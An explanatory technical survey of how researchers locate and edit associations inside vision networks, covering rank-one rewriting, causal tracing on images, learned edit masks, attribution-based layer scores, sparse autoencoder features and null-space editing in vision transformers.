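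The same method can remove features from images. The church generator had learned to imitate the watermarks on stock photographs, and in 1,000 images it produced 64 visible watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Switching off the 30 internal units most closely correlated with the watermark text removed all the watermarks in the middle but left 6 at the bottom. Switching off 60 units left 4 watermarks and began to distort the buildings. A rank-one edit removed all the watermarks. Glasses were harder to remove from faces. A rank-three edit erased most of them but left the side pieces on some faces, and the distortion caused by the lenses remained.

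The most interesting edit changes a relationship between distant objects. A network that generates kitchen scenes had learned to pair bright windows with reflections on shiny tables, so adding a window also added reflections. Bau and colleagues took 15 pairs of scenes that differed only in their windows, and searched for a rank-one change that would make tables dim when there was a window and bright when there was not. The edited network reversed the relationship. This resembles a false belief about light more than a hat on a horse does, but the evidence is thinner, because the paper shows example pictures and does not count how often the reversal holds. The researchers also tried every layer and kept the one where the edit worked best, so the result does not show that they had located the rule before editing it.

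### From generators to classifiers

A generator outputs a picture, so a user can paste a hat onto it to show what the network should produce. A classifier outputs only class scores, so Santurkar and colleagues change the input image instead. They use a pair of images, called an exemplar, to show the network that two things should count as the same. For example, if a classifier fails to recognise cars with wooden wheels, an exemplar can show it that wooden wheels should count as ordinary wheels.

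1. The user chooses an image of a car and marks the pixels that show a wheel. This marking is called the mask.
2. The user makes a copy in which the wheel is wooden. The original and the copy form the exemplar.
3. The network processes the copy as far as the chosen layer. The vectors that enter the layer where the wooden wheel is are the keys.
4. The network processes the original through the same layer. The vectors that leave the layer where the ordinary wheel is are the values. The mask, scaled down to the size of the layer's grid, identifies the right points in both cases.
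5. A numerical search finds the rank-one change to the layer's weights that best sends the keys to the values.

In the last step, the many keys from one wheel share a single direction, which Santurkar and colleagues obtain from the keys' strongest common component. They estimate C from the keys of an entire test set. The procedure never uses the label "car". If the edit works, later layers receive the signal for an ordinary wheel whenever an image contains a wooden one, so the edit should also help with scooters and trucks.

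In the fifth step, applying the condition to the whole image worked better than applying it only to the region marked by the mask. Outside that region the two images are the same, so the condition there requires the layer to keep producing the same output. Santurkar and colleagues suspect that this protects the layer's other associations. Removing the rank-one limit made the edits much less effective, probably because the weights then fitted the few exemplars too closely.

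### Snowy roads and the word "iPod"

Santurkar and colleagues first tested the method on VGG16, a standard convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They wanted the classifier to recognise vehicles on snow. They took a photograph of a police van as the exemplar, marked the road and replaced it with the texture of snow. They then edited the last convolutional layer to map "snowy road" to "road". To test the edit, they collected real photographs of snowy scenes from seven other classes, including fire trucks, school buses and traffic lights, with about 20 photographs in most classes.

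They compared the edit with two kinds of fine-tuning on the same exemplar. Local fine-tuning trains only the chosen layer, while global fine-tuning also trains every layer after it. Both train the network to label the altered image correctly as "police van". The edit reduced errors across several of the test classes, but neither kind of fine-tuning improved accuracy. This is to be expected, because a network can learn to call one snowy picture a police van without learning to treat snow as road, and learning that one label doesn't help it recognize a fire truck in snow.

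An edit that makes snow look like road could harm classes in which snow is a useful clue, such as "ski". Santurkar and colleagues checked this on the 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow. Accuracy fell from 92.27 per cent before the edit to 91.05 per cent afterwards, a loss of three images. That is reassuring for this edit, but the total could hide a larger loss in a single class that depends on snow. The researchers warn against such an edit if some classes cannot be recognised without snow.

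Their other case involved CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, which can classify an image by comparing it with the names of possible classes. Goh and others had shown that sticking a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on a household object makes CLIP classify the object as an iPod. Santurkar and colleagues reproduced this with six objects, including a teapot, a mug and a vase. They then edited CLIP using one exemplar, in which the altered image showed the word and the original showed a blank white area in its place, so that the edit mapped "iPod" to blank.

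The edit corrected every error, whether the exemplar was a photograph of a teapot with a handwritten label or an ImageNet picture of a can opener with typed text pasted on. The can opener is more convincing evidence because it was not one of the six test objects. Local fine-tuning corrected only some of the errors. Global fine-tuning corrected most of them but damaged the network in other ways. After training on the teapot, CLIP associated the word "iPod" with teapots and became much worse at recognising pictures of real iPods. The edited network recognised them about as well as before.

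### A larger test with altered images

Santurkar and colleagues also made test images automatically, because six household objects and around 130 snowy photographs are not much evidence. One network finds a concept, such as grass, road or wheels, in existing photographs. Another redraws that part of the photograph in a different style, such as snow, graffiti or wood. They tested VGG and ResNet classifiers (ResNet is another family of convolutional networks) trained on either ImageNet or a collection of photographs of places.

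Each edit uses a few exemplars from a single class, for example three cars with wooden wheels. The test then asks how the network does on other altered images, both in that class and in other classes. It includes only images that the network had classified correctly before the alteration, since an edit about wooden wheels cannot be expected to correct unrelated mistakes. The measure is

errors corrected = (errors before the edit − errors after the edit) / errors before the edit

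If a network misclassifies 40 altered images before an edit and 30 afterwards, the edit has corrected 25 per cent of the errors. If it misclassifies 50 afterwards, the score is −25 per cent. Santurkar and colleagues also excluded settings that reduced accuracy on ordinary test images by more than 0.25 percentage points.

Fine-tuning and editing both corrected errors in the class that supplied the exemplars. On other classes, editing often reduced errors by more than 20 percentage points with only three exemplars, while fine-tuning usually caused more errors than it corrected. The same was true for textures absent from the exemplars, such as a different kind of wood. Fine-tuning still did worse than editing when given more exemplars or allowed a larger drop in overall accuracy, and these changes often made its results on other classes worse.

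This is good evidence that the edit generalises, because it changes how the network responds to a concept and not only to a label. However, the researchers chose the layer and training settings for each combination of concept and style by checking results on 30 per cent of the altered images, which a user with only three exemplars could not do. They chose the settings for fine-tuning in the same way, so the comparison is fair, but the absolute scores may be higher than a user would get. This objection applies less to the experiments with snow and iPods, which used settings from the large test without tuning them on the new photographs.

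It is less clear that the edits succeed because layers are memories. Brown and colleagues repeated this kind of test with 17 concepts and 8 styles, and added a method that, like rewriting, limits the change to low rank but ignores C and the theory of keys and values. It searches for any such change that makes the layer respond to the altered image as it does to the original. They concluded that much of rewriting's effectiveness comes from the limit on rank alone. The theory may still contribute something, since edits made without it lost more accuracy when the researchers blurred or otherwise corrupted the test images. Their code for rewriting also differed slightly from the original by subtracting the average key before computing C, and they had not yet determined how much this mattered.

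### What the user has to know in advance

ROME needs a sentence with a subject and a new object. For Santurkar and colleagues' method, *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (2024) lists three requirements, which are the new concept, its location in the image and the concept that should replace it. Unless the user knows that snow is causing the errors, they have nothing to alter in the exemplar. They need the location to make the altered copy, even when the fifth step ignores the mask. Without a replacement concept, there is no original image to supply the values. A user who knows only that the classifier gets certain photographs wrong has none of this information.

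The tool that alters concepts can help with the first requirement. If accuracy on a class falls when the grass in its images changes, the network probably relies on grass to recognise that class. Santurkar and colleagues found that changing the grass reduced VGG16's accuracy on croquet balls by 25 per cent but did not affect its accuracy on collies. The effect also varied between networks. Altering the trees reduced one ResNet's accuracy on three-toed sloths by more than 30 per cent, but reduced VGG16's by less than 5 per cent. This test can identify an association in the network's behaviour, but not the layer that holds it. It also works only for concepts that another network has already learned to find in images.

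Because v∗ is always a copy of the network's response to some other image, the edit can only redirect one concept to another that the network already represents. ROME doesn't have this restriction because it searches for its value. The rank-one formula would also work with a value found by a similar search in a classifier, but the search would need a target. The only targets available in the output are class labels, and a target such as a higher score for "car" would not specify that wooden wheels are wheels.

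Redirection can also be too broad. To correct the classifier that relies too much on wheels to recognise cars, a user could map "wheel" to a blank area, as the researchers did with the word "iPod". But the scores for "bus" and "bicycle" draw on the same layer, so those classes would also lose the evidence of wheels. This kind of edit changes how the network processes wheels in general, so it cannot weaken only their link with "car".

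### From images to language and back

Bau and colleagues end their paper by suggesting that rewriting rules in other kinds of networks would become increasingly attractive, and they give GPT-3, then a new language model, as an example. ROME followed two years later, and *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, extended the least-squares calculation to batches of new pairs. The language researchers mainly added causal tracing and the search for a value.

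Researchers have since brought some of those additions back to image networks. *X-Edit* (2026) uses causal tracing to choose which layers to edit in vision transformers that classify medical images, then restricts the edits to directions meant to preserve existing associations.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, stay closer to the 2021 method and turn its main limitation into an advantage. They argue that redirection is what is needed when a network already responds correctly to clean images but something in the input causes an error. One of their tests uses classifiers with a backdoor, where an attacker has altered the training images so that a small pattern makes the network output a label the attacker chose. The edit takes its key from an image with the pattern and its value from the same image without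 it. On ImageNet, a rank-one edit of the last layer, based on a single clean image, reduced the attack's success rate from 87.2 to 3.0 per cent, while overall accuracy fell from 69.1 to 67.9 per cent. Fine-tuning on one clean image reduced the success rate only to 79.9 per cent.

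## Finding which part of a vision network to edit

The rank-one formula changes one layer, but the user has to choose which one. Bau and colleagues tried every layer, Santurkar and colleagues chose by checking results on altered images, and many others use the last convolutional layer. Causal tracing can guide the choice in a language model, but it relies on the subject's name, which a photograph doesn't contain. Researchers who edit vision networks have therefore tried adding noise to the whole image, training a second network to pick which weights to edit, comparing a faulty image with a clean copy, and searching for internal features that respond to a concept.

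### Causal tracing on images

*X-Edit* applies causal tracing to medical images that a vision transformer has misclassified. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the vectors that represent the image patches, restores one feed-forward layer's clean activations, and measures how much the probability of the correct label recovers. It measures this at the class token, an extra token that a vision transformer processes along with the patches. The classification head usually computes the scores from this token.

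The method makes 32 corrupted runs for each image and edits the three layers with the largest recovery, so the edited layers can differ from image to image. Because the noise covers all the patches, the trace can identify which layers mattered but not which part of the image did.

Meng and colleagues traced facts that the model already predicted correctly, so restoring a clean activation brought back a right answer. X-Edit traces images that the network misclassifies, so it is less clear what restoring an activation would bring back. Suppose the true label is "melanoma", and the clean run gives it a probability of 0.2 against 0.7 for "mole". If noise lowers the 0.2 to 0.05, restoring a layer can bring back some of the lost 0.15, which reflects evidence for melanoma that the network had detected but that was too weak to decide the result. The trace then favours the layers that contribute most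 to the right answer, which may not be the layers that cause the error. If the noise instead raises the probability of "melanoma", restoring a clean layer tends to bring the error back, which gives the layer a negative score.

The paper describes the traced layers as governing the erroneous prediction, but a trace to find such layers would follow the probability of "mole", the erroneous prediction. Editing layers that already carry some evidence for the correct label may still be a good strategy. The experiments don't show whether it is, because they vary the number of edited layers without comparing traced layers with others. Editing more layers corrected more errors but reduced accuracy more.

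Researchers can trace individual patches if they have a text that names what to look for. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, found that causal tracing had seen only limited use in models that combine images and text. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, have since traced the image encoder of CLIP one token at a time. CLIP computes a similarity score s between an image and a query such as "the lady with the blue shirt", and the measure is the share of the lost similarity that one restored token brings back:

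Γ = (s restored − s corrupted) / (s clean − s corrupted)

Over 100 samples, the correlation between a token's Γ and how much its patch overlapped a box drawn around the named object was 0.062, so the tokens that mattered most were hardly more likely than others to lie on the object. In six larger models that can answer questions about images, the correlation was below 0.1.

In one of their examples, a token with a Γ of 0.718 had an overlap of only 0.049. This is less striking than it looks, because the overlap measure divides the shared area by the combined area, so a patch that lies entirely inside a box twenty times its size scores just 0.05. This objection does not apply to several other highly ranked tokens, which had no overlap. A likely explanation is that attention moves information between tokens, so after a few layers a background token can carry information about the lady. If so,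 an editor who takes keys from the patches that show an object, as Santurkar and colleagues did in convolutional networks, may take the wrong ones in a transformer.

The amount recovered also depends on how the image is corrupted. In Qwen-2.5, the strongest token recovered an average of 54 per cent of the similarity when Kumar S and colleagues added noise from a diffusion process to the image, and 80 per cent when they blurred it. X-Edit uses one kind of noise at one strength.

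### A mask learned from pasted pictures

*Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* uses training instead of tracing to find which part of the network to edit. The user supplies only a misclassified image and its correct label and does not need to know which concept caused the error or where it appears.

To narrow the search, the researchers took a vision transformer with 12 blocks and 100 photographs of volleyball that it had labelled "basketball". They fine-tuned either the feed-forward layers or the attention layers in each group of three consecutive blocks. Feed-forward layers 8 to 10 gave the best balance between generalisation and locality, while changing attention layers harmed locality. Meng and colleagues' results in GPT-2 XL also favoured feed-forward layers, but their trace peaked proportionally earlier, at layer 15 of 48. The researchers used layers 8 to 10 for every later experiment,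 although the evidence for choosing them comes from a single kind of mistake.

Within the three layers, a hypernetwork, which is a network whose output controls another network, selects which weights to edit. It outputs a mask, a list of on-off switches for rows or columns of the weight matrices. Training the hypernetwork requires many examples of errors with known corrections. These are expensive to collect, so the researchers made artificial ones with CutMix, which pastes part of one image onto another. Each round of training has four steps.

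1. Paste a patch from an unrelated image onto a photograph, which usually changes the class probabilities.
2. Let the hypernetwork propose a mask for the pasted image.
3. Fine-tune only the weights in the mask, for five steps, so that the network gives the pasted image the probabilities it gave to the original photograph.
4. Adjust the hypernetwork to reduce the error that remains after those five steps, plus a penalty for the size of the mask.

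The hypernetwork learns to predict which weights a short fine-tuning run should change. When the vision network makes a real error, the hypernetwork outputs a mask that selects weights, and the user fine-tunes only those weights on the one image. A threshold sets how many weights the edit can change, from 12.4 per cent of the network down to 0.83 per cent in the experiments.

The network had mislabelled all the test images. They included 2,354 photographs in 16 groups, such as ambulances labelled as minibuses, and two groups of AI-generated images: 860 in the style of oil paintings and 1,092 under stage lighting. An edit based on one image should correct the rest of its group (generalisation) without changing the labels of a separate set of 2,071 images (locality). These lie close to the boundary between two classes, where a small change in the network is most likely to alter the label. Nearly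 every method corrected the image used for the edit. The learned mask gave the best combinations of generalisation and locality, and ROME generalised poorly. However, the researchers applied ROME to the last feed-forward layer, outside the range they had favoured after their own search, so the comparison may understate how well it can perform.

They also tested whether it mattered which weights were edited or only how many. Random masks of the same size did about as well as fine-tuning with a penalty that keeps most weights unchanged. When the edit changed less than 1.65 per cent of the network's weights, random masks did clearly worse than the learned ones. Location therefore matters most for very small edits, and part of the benefit of larger masks comes from limiting how many weights change.

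The masks are also specific to the kind of error. Masks for two images from the same group shared many more weights than masks for images from different groups. But a mask does not show what association the selected weights store. The hypernetwork learns only where fine-tuning works, and fine-tuning those weights may override an association stored in other weights.

### Scoring layers by attribution

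Yang and colleagues removed backdoors with rank-one edits. Their method starts from a corrupted image x̃ and a clean copy x. They first edited eight layers of a ResNet-18 one at a time. The best layer to edit differed between datasets and between backdoors and other faults, so no single layer, including the customary last one, was best in every case.

They explain this with a first-order approximation. Let Δ be the gap between the network's outputs for x and x̃. A small rank-one edit of layer l, with step size η, changes the gap to approximately

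Δ − η × G_l

where G_l is the rate at which editing layer l closes the gap. This rate depends on the images as well as the layer, and nothing guarantees that the same layer will have the highest rate for every fault.

To estimate G_l without editing anything, the method changes x̃ gradually into x and follows each output feature i of the layer:

M_i = (f_i(x) − f_i(x̃)) × average slope of the network's output with respect to f_i along the way

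A feature's attribution is how much the feature changes when the corruption is removed, multiplied by how strongly the output depends on it. If removing a trigger lowers a feature from 3 to 1, and the score for the attacker's label rises by 0.5 for each unit of that feature, the attribution is −2 × 0.5 = −1.

Added up over a layer, the attributions equal the total change in the output. This holds for every layer as long as all the information passes through it (ResNets have shortcuts that carry information around some layers). Equal totals cannot rank the layers, so the method brings in the rank-one editing direction C⁻¹k∗:

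score of layer l = ‖M (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The method edits the layer with the highest score, recomputes the scores, and may then move to another layer. It stops when the gap is small enough or the edits have lowered accuracy by a preset limit.

The table compares this procedure with editing only the last layer. For backdoors, it shows the percentage of attacks that succeed. For spurious features, irrelevant patterns that appeared alongside one class in training, it shows how many percentage points higher accuracy is when the pattern is present. Lower is better for both measures. The skin edits used ten clean images, and the others used one.

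| Fault | Before | Last layer only | Located layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 (small images) | 99.9 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Backdoor, ImageNet | 87.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Backdoor with another logo, ImageNet | 78.2 | 15.2 | 6.2 |
| Spurious logo, ImageNet | 10.4 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Coloured patches in photographs of skin | 26.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from rank-one editing itself, and locating the layer adds a smaller but consistent gain. On ImageNet with the first logo, that gain came with a further 1.1-point drop in overall accuracy. The located version can also edit several layers in turn, which may explain part of its advantage. The skin photographs are the most useful case in practice because the coloured patches were already in a real medical dataset.

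Yang and colleagues write that the methods for locating layers in language models do not apply to vision classifiers because those methods depend on analysing tokens. X-Edit, which appeared two months later, is a counterexample, because the patches of a vision transformer are tokens. The claim fits the convolutional networks in Yang and colleagues' experiments better, though the lack of tokens is only part of the reason. In a network that is a simple chain of layers, restoring the whole clean output of any one layer restores the clean result exactly, so every layer would get a perfect score. A transformer's feed-forward layer only adds a contribution to a running total that also passes around it. Restoring that contribution leaves the rest of the total corrupted, so different layers get different scores. In a chain of convolutional layers, a trace would have to restore only some of the grid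 points or features to be informative.

### Keys outside the stored range

The rank-one formula is meant to protect the pairs that a layer already stores, but it represents them only through C, a summary of a sample of keys. Yang and colleagues prove a lemma about new keys that are not linear combinations of the sampled keys. Such a key has a remainder r at right angles to every sampled key, so Cr = 0 and C has no inverse. Adding a small number λ to the diagonal of C makes it invertible, but the inverse then turns r into r/λ, which can be very large. Yang and colleagues conclude that the remainder disrupts the layer's existing associations.

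A small example suggests a different conclusion. Suppose the sampled keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the new key k∗ is (1, 0, 1), and λ is 0.01. The remainder is then (0, 0, 1), and the editing direction is about (0.99, 0, 100). The next table gives the change in the layer's output as a percentage of the change for k∗.

| Input to the layer | In the sample? | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1), the new key | no | 100% |
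| (1, 0, 0) | yes | 1% |
| (0, 1, 0) | yes | 0% |
| (0, 0, 1) | no | 99% |

The remainder barely affects the sampled keys because it is at right angles to them, but it does its damage on inputs that the sample missed. X-Edit uses the same property to limit damage by confining its edits to directions nearly absent from a set of correctly classified images, so its safety depends on how representative those images are.

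Editing the same image can be safer in one layer than in another because each layer has its own keys. An unusual object may produce a familiar key in one layer and an unfamiliar one in the next. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by correcting only faults that were present in training. A network with a backdoor has already processed images with the trigger, so a sample that includes those images covers the key. A sample may not cover the key for an object the network has never seen, such as a wooden wheel.

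### Locating a concept as a feature

Tracing, masks and attribution scores all start from an error in the output, while other methods start from a concept and look for a direction in the activations that represents it. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned collection. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how to train one on activations from randomly chosen image patches at one layer of a vision transformer. A researcher then looks at the patches where a feature is strongest, guesses what it represents, and tests the guess by changing the feature's strength. This edits only the activations, so to make the change permanent, the user has to leave the autoencoder in the network or find a weight edit with the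 same effect.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) measured how precisely such changes control CLIP's output. Only 10 to 15 per cent of neurons and features were steerable, but an autoencoder has so many features that it offered thousands more steerable ones than the original network. Suppressing selected features gave the best defence then known against written labels that mislead CLIP, like the "iPod" sign that Santurkar and colleagues neutralised with a weight edit. It also improved results on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, and worked best in the middle layers.

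A feature can also expose an unwanted association that nobody specified in advance. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces how features in successive layers combine to produce a class score. In ImageNet, photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and networks learn to treat graffiti as evidence for "freight car". The researchers examined one image from each of seven classes known to have such associations, and found the unwanted feature in all seven. Switching off these features made the network rely less on the associations.

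Researchers can easily misread a feature if they label it from the image patches where it is most active. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) gives the example of a feature that seemed to stand for despair. It was most active on a patch of bare floor, so they would have labelled it "floor", but tracing its activation back through the network showed that spilled pills elsewhere in the picture had caused it. Kumar S and colleagues found the same gap between position and content in CLIP.

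*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests features in a convolutional network that identifies aircraft. To assess whether a feature is associated with evidence that the classifier uses, the researchers set it to zero, either where it was strongest or at all 49 points of the grid. They then measured the effect on the true class's score and whether the predicted class changed. They compared the results with those from suppressing a random feature and from passing the activations through the autoencoder unchanged. The second comparison is necessary because an autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, which alters the output even when no feature is suppressed.

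*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) changes a feature of the class token indirectly, by intervening on the patch features that feed into it. The effect levelled off only once the intervention included at least 128 patch features. This suggests that one feature can depend on many others, so a concept that looks like one unit at the end of the network may have no single source earlier on.

The clearest failure so far concerns attention heads, the separate attention operations that run side by side in each layer. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) identifies one head in a vision transformer that attends to text printed in the corners of chest X-rays. It did so in 62 per cent of images, and in those images the ratio of its attention on the corners to its attention on the lungs was about 75 times as high as in the rest. Disabling this head and the two others the researchers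 had identified did not detectably change the output (p = 0.532), even though this head had looked like an ideal target for an edit. The researchers infer that the information about the text is spread too widely for removing three heads to matter. Alternatively, the network may attend to the text without relying on it for the diagnosis, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

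### Whether location predicts where editing works

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested whether tracing finds the right place to edit in a language model, GPT-J. If it does, an edit should work better at layers where the trace for that fact is strong. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, the researchers traced the layers and then used ROME to edit the fact separately at nine different layers. They measured success as the increase in the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

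The tracing results did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. There was not much variation to explain, since ROME scored above 96 per cent at every layer except the last, but the same pattern held for other editing methods and for tests of rewordings and neighbouring facts.

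They then tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model give the right answer when its input is noisy. Only the last was clearly related to tracing, and even then tracing explained just 3 per cent more of the variation. That edit is the most similar to tracing, because both involve recovering an answer from a noisy input. X-Edit has the same mismatch as the other edits, because it traces with noisy images and then edits the network to handle clean ones.

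The suggested explanation is that layers add to a running total, so a change in one layer can override what several others have contributed. If so, a fact could be stored in many different layers, and tracing finds the ones where it happens to be stored. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found that the best possible edits at randomly chosen places in a language model could work as well as adjusting the whole model, so a successful edit is little evidence that its location held the behaviour.

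Later work on language models qualifies these findings without overturning them. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines two models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing results and editing success across layers was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other. Both correlations are based on averages over many facts, and tracing can find layers that work well on average without helping to choose layers for a particular fact. Traces of particular facts are also unstable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) places the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt. X-Edit uses tracing to choose layers separately for each image, which is the use with the least support in language models.

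*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests edits to Gemma3, a model that accepts images but answers in text. It compares editing the last three layers with editing layers chosen by tracing. Reliability was almost the same (94.8 and 95.2 per cent). The traced layers scored higher on a more detailed test of generalisation (75.0 against 70.9) but lower on the matching test of locality (17.4 against 19.8).

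Yang and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test for image classifiers. They edited each layer of 12 networks separately, ranked the layers by the results, and checked whether their attribution score had picked the best one.

| Network | Number tested | Layers to choose from | Best layer scored highest | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 8 | 80% | 13% |
| ResNet-34 | 5 | 16 | 80% | 6% |
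| EfficientNet-B4 | 2 | 12 | 50% | 8% |

The best layer was always among the five with the highest scores, so location predicts editing success here, at least in a small sample. This does not contradict the result for GPT-J, because causal tracing measures which activations carry the answer, whereas the attribution score uses the direction of the planned edit to estimate how much that edit would achieve. The learned mask is similar to the attribution score, since its training rewards successful edits. Both methods may work because they search for a good place to edit rather than for where the network stores an association.

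In GPT-J, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace. Yang and colleagues compare their choice with the last layer, but not with the single layer that works best on average. Someone could run the same test on X-Edit by editing every layer for each misclassified image and checking whether the traced layers do better than a fixed set.

### Memorised images

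A layer may also be the wrong unit to look for. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) studied the simplest association an image classifier can hold, the link between one image and its label. They gave 10 per cent of the training images random wrong labels. No general rule connects such an image to its label, so a network that outputs the label must have memorised it. Earlier researchers had argued that memorisation happens in the last few layers.

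Maini and colleagues tested this by resetting one layer to its state before training, then retraining only that layer on the correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last ones, the network still gave the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the retraining had not used those images. The other layers must have held enough information to produce those labels. If the network had stopped producing the wrong labels, that would not have shown that the reset layer had stored them, because the retraining might have arrived at a different solution.

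They then searched for individual neurons, counting a whole channel (one feature across the grid) as a neuron in convolutional layers. For each image, they switched off the most important neuron, then the next, until the network's predicted label changed. The search avoided neurons whose loss would harm predictions on other images. Changing the label meant switching off an average of 5.1 neurons for memorised images and 15.7 for ordinary ones. The important neurons were scattered over several layers, which were much the same for both kinds of image.

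A memorised label is therefore easy to disrupt but hard to assign to a layer. This is a problem for rank-one editing, which changes one layer at a time, and it favours methods that can select a few weights across several layers, as the learned mask does within its three layers. An association such as "wheels count towards car" might be even harder to locate, because it draws on thousands of photographs, and even a single ordinary image depended on three times as many neurons as a memorised one. But the number of neurons needed to change a label measures how fragile the label is, so it is only indirect evidence of where the association is stored.

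Maini and colleagues also found a way to choose, before training, where a network stores memorised examples. Their method, example-tied dropout, keeps some neurons active for every image and assigns each image a few others that are active only when the network trains on that image. When they switched off all the assigned neurons after training on CIFAR-10, the share of mislabelled images that still received their wrong labels fell from 99.3 to 3.1 per cent, while accuracy on new images rose from 79.3 to 82.7 per cent. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9 to 90.8 per cent, and most of the images the network now got wrong were ambiguous or unusual ones that it had probably had to memorise as well. The method must be used from the start of training, so it cannot be used on a network that is already trained.

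## Correcting errors in vision transformers and measuring the damage

A hospital that uses an image classifier usually discovers the classifier's faults one misclassified image at a time, often without learning what caused the errors. Once researchers have used tracing or a learned mask to choose where to edit, they still have to change the weights so that the network labels these images correctly and its labels for other images stay the same.

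### Keeping an edit away from stored keys

*X-Edit* takes its formula from *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced it for language models. The rank-one formula minimises the change to a layer's stored pairs, whereas the *AlphaEdit* formula is designed to leave them unchanged. After tracing has picked the layers, the edit takes five steps.

1. Collect 500 training images that the network classifies correctly, called anchors. Record the vector that enters the layer at each anchor's class token, and make these keys the columns of a matrix K₀.
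2. Split K₀K₀ᵀ into its eigenvectors. These are directions at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalue of each measures how strongly the anchor keys point that way.
3. Keep only the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.01, and make them the columns of a matrix Û. The projection P = ÛÛᵀ then removes from any vector the part that lies in directions the anchors use. The directions that remain form the null space.
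4. For each misclassified image, record its key and search for a value that leads to the right label. With these keys in K₁ and the values in V₁, the gap is R = V₁ − WK₁.
5. Add to the weights W the change

D = R K₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix and K_p holds the keys from earlier edits. Among all changes confined to the null space, D is the one that minimises

|(W + D)K₁ − V₁|² + |DK_p|² + |D|²

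The three terms penalise the remaining gap, any disturbance to earlier edits, and the size of the change. The anchors need no term because P removes their keys, so D does not change their outputs. The editor needs only the matrix K₀K₀ᵀ at this stage, so a hospital could correct errors without access to the original patients' images.

A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how this works. Let W be the identity matrix and let (1, 0) be the only anchor key, so that P keeps just the second coordinate. Suppose the key k = (1, 3) should return (11, 3). The gap R is (10, 0). With one key and no earlier edits, the formula reduces to

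D = R(Pk)ᵀ / (1 + |Pk|²)

Since Pk is (0, 3), D has the rows (0, 3) and (0, 0). The edited layer returns (10, 3) for the new key, which closes nine tenths of the gap. The penalty on size keeps it from closing the rest. The layer still returns (1, 0) for the anchor, but it now returns (3, 1) for (0, 1), an input that no anchor covers.

The share of the gap that an edit closes depends on how much of the new key survives the projection.

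| New key | After projection | Gap closed | Change for the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (0, 3) | 90% | none |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 50% | none |
| (3, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) | 1% | none |
| (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 0% | none |

The last key, (2, 0), is twice the anchor, (1, 0), so any matrix that preserves the anchor's output also preserves the key's, and no method could edit it under this constraint. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes the same weakness in language models, where the projection can limit an edit whose key overlaps heavily with existing ones. This weakness could matter for diagnosis, since a melanoma that the network misclassifies as a mole may have a key similar to those of the moles among the anchors.

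Earlier edits get weaker protection than anchors, because the formula penalises changes to them but doesn't prevent them. Suppose a second edit in the example has the key (0, 1). Without the K_p term, it would close half of its gap and shift the output for (1, 3) by one and a half times that gap. With the term, it shifts the earlier output by only three elevenths of the gap but closes just one eleventh of it, so each correction makes the next one less effective.

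### What the guarantee covers

The algebra guarantees only that the edited layer returns the same output for the anchor keys, which is narrower than the paper's claim of a mathematical guarantee that edits will not disturb what the network has already learned. Test images have their own keys, and the output for a key unlike the anchors' can change a lot, as it did for (0, 1), so test accuracy can fall even when the formula works perfectly.

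Even the anchor images are not fully protected from an edit. X-Edit collects keys only at the class token, but a feed-forward layer applies the same weights to every token. An edit can therefore change the layer's output for an anchor's image patches, and attention in later layers can carry that change to the class token.

The threshold in the third step is another gap. Fang and colleagues note that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so the method treats small ones as zero. In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) measured the consequences in Llama 3. The protected outputs shifted a little with each edit, and over 2,000 edits the shift often exceeded that of MEMIT, which has no projection. Fang and colleagues use 100,000 keys, which typically leave no direction entirely free. In a standard base-size vision transformer, which has 768 dimensions, 500 anchors supply only 500 keys and so leave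 at least 268 directions exactly free. But 500 anchors represent far fewer of the inputs that the layer will meet.

It is also uncertain how much of the protection comes from the projection. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) switched off the projection in AlphaEdit and got nearly the same results on Llama 3, where the penalty on the size of the change provided most of the protection. When the projection removed more directions, the model retained neighbouring facts better but more edits failed. X-Edit uses both the projection and the penalty, and its experiments do not separate their effects. However, larger anchor sets reduced the loss of accuracy, which suggests that the projection contributes there.

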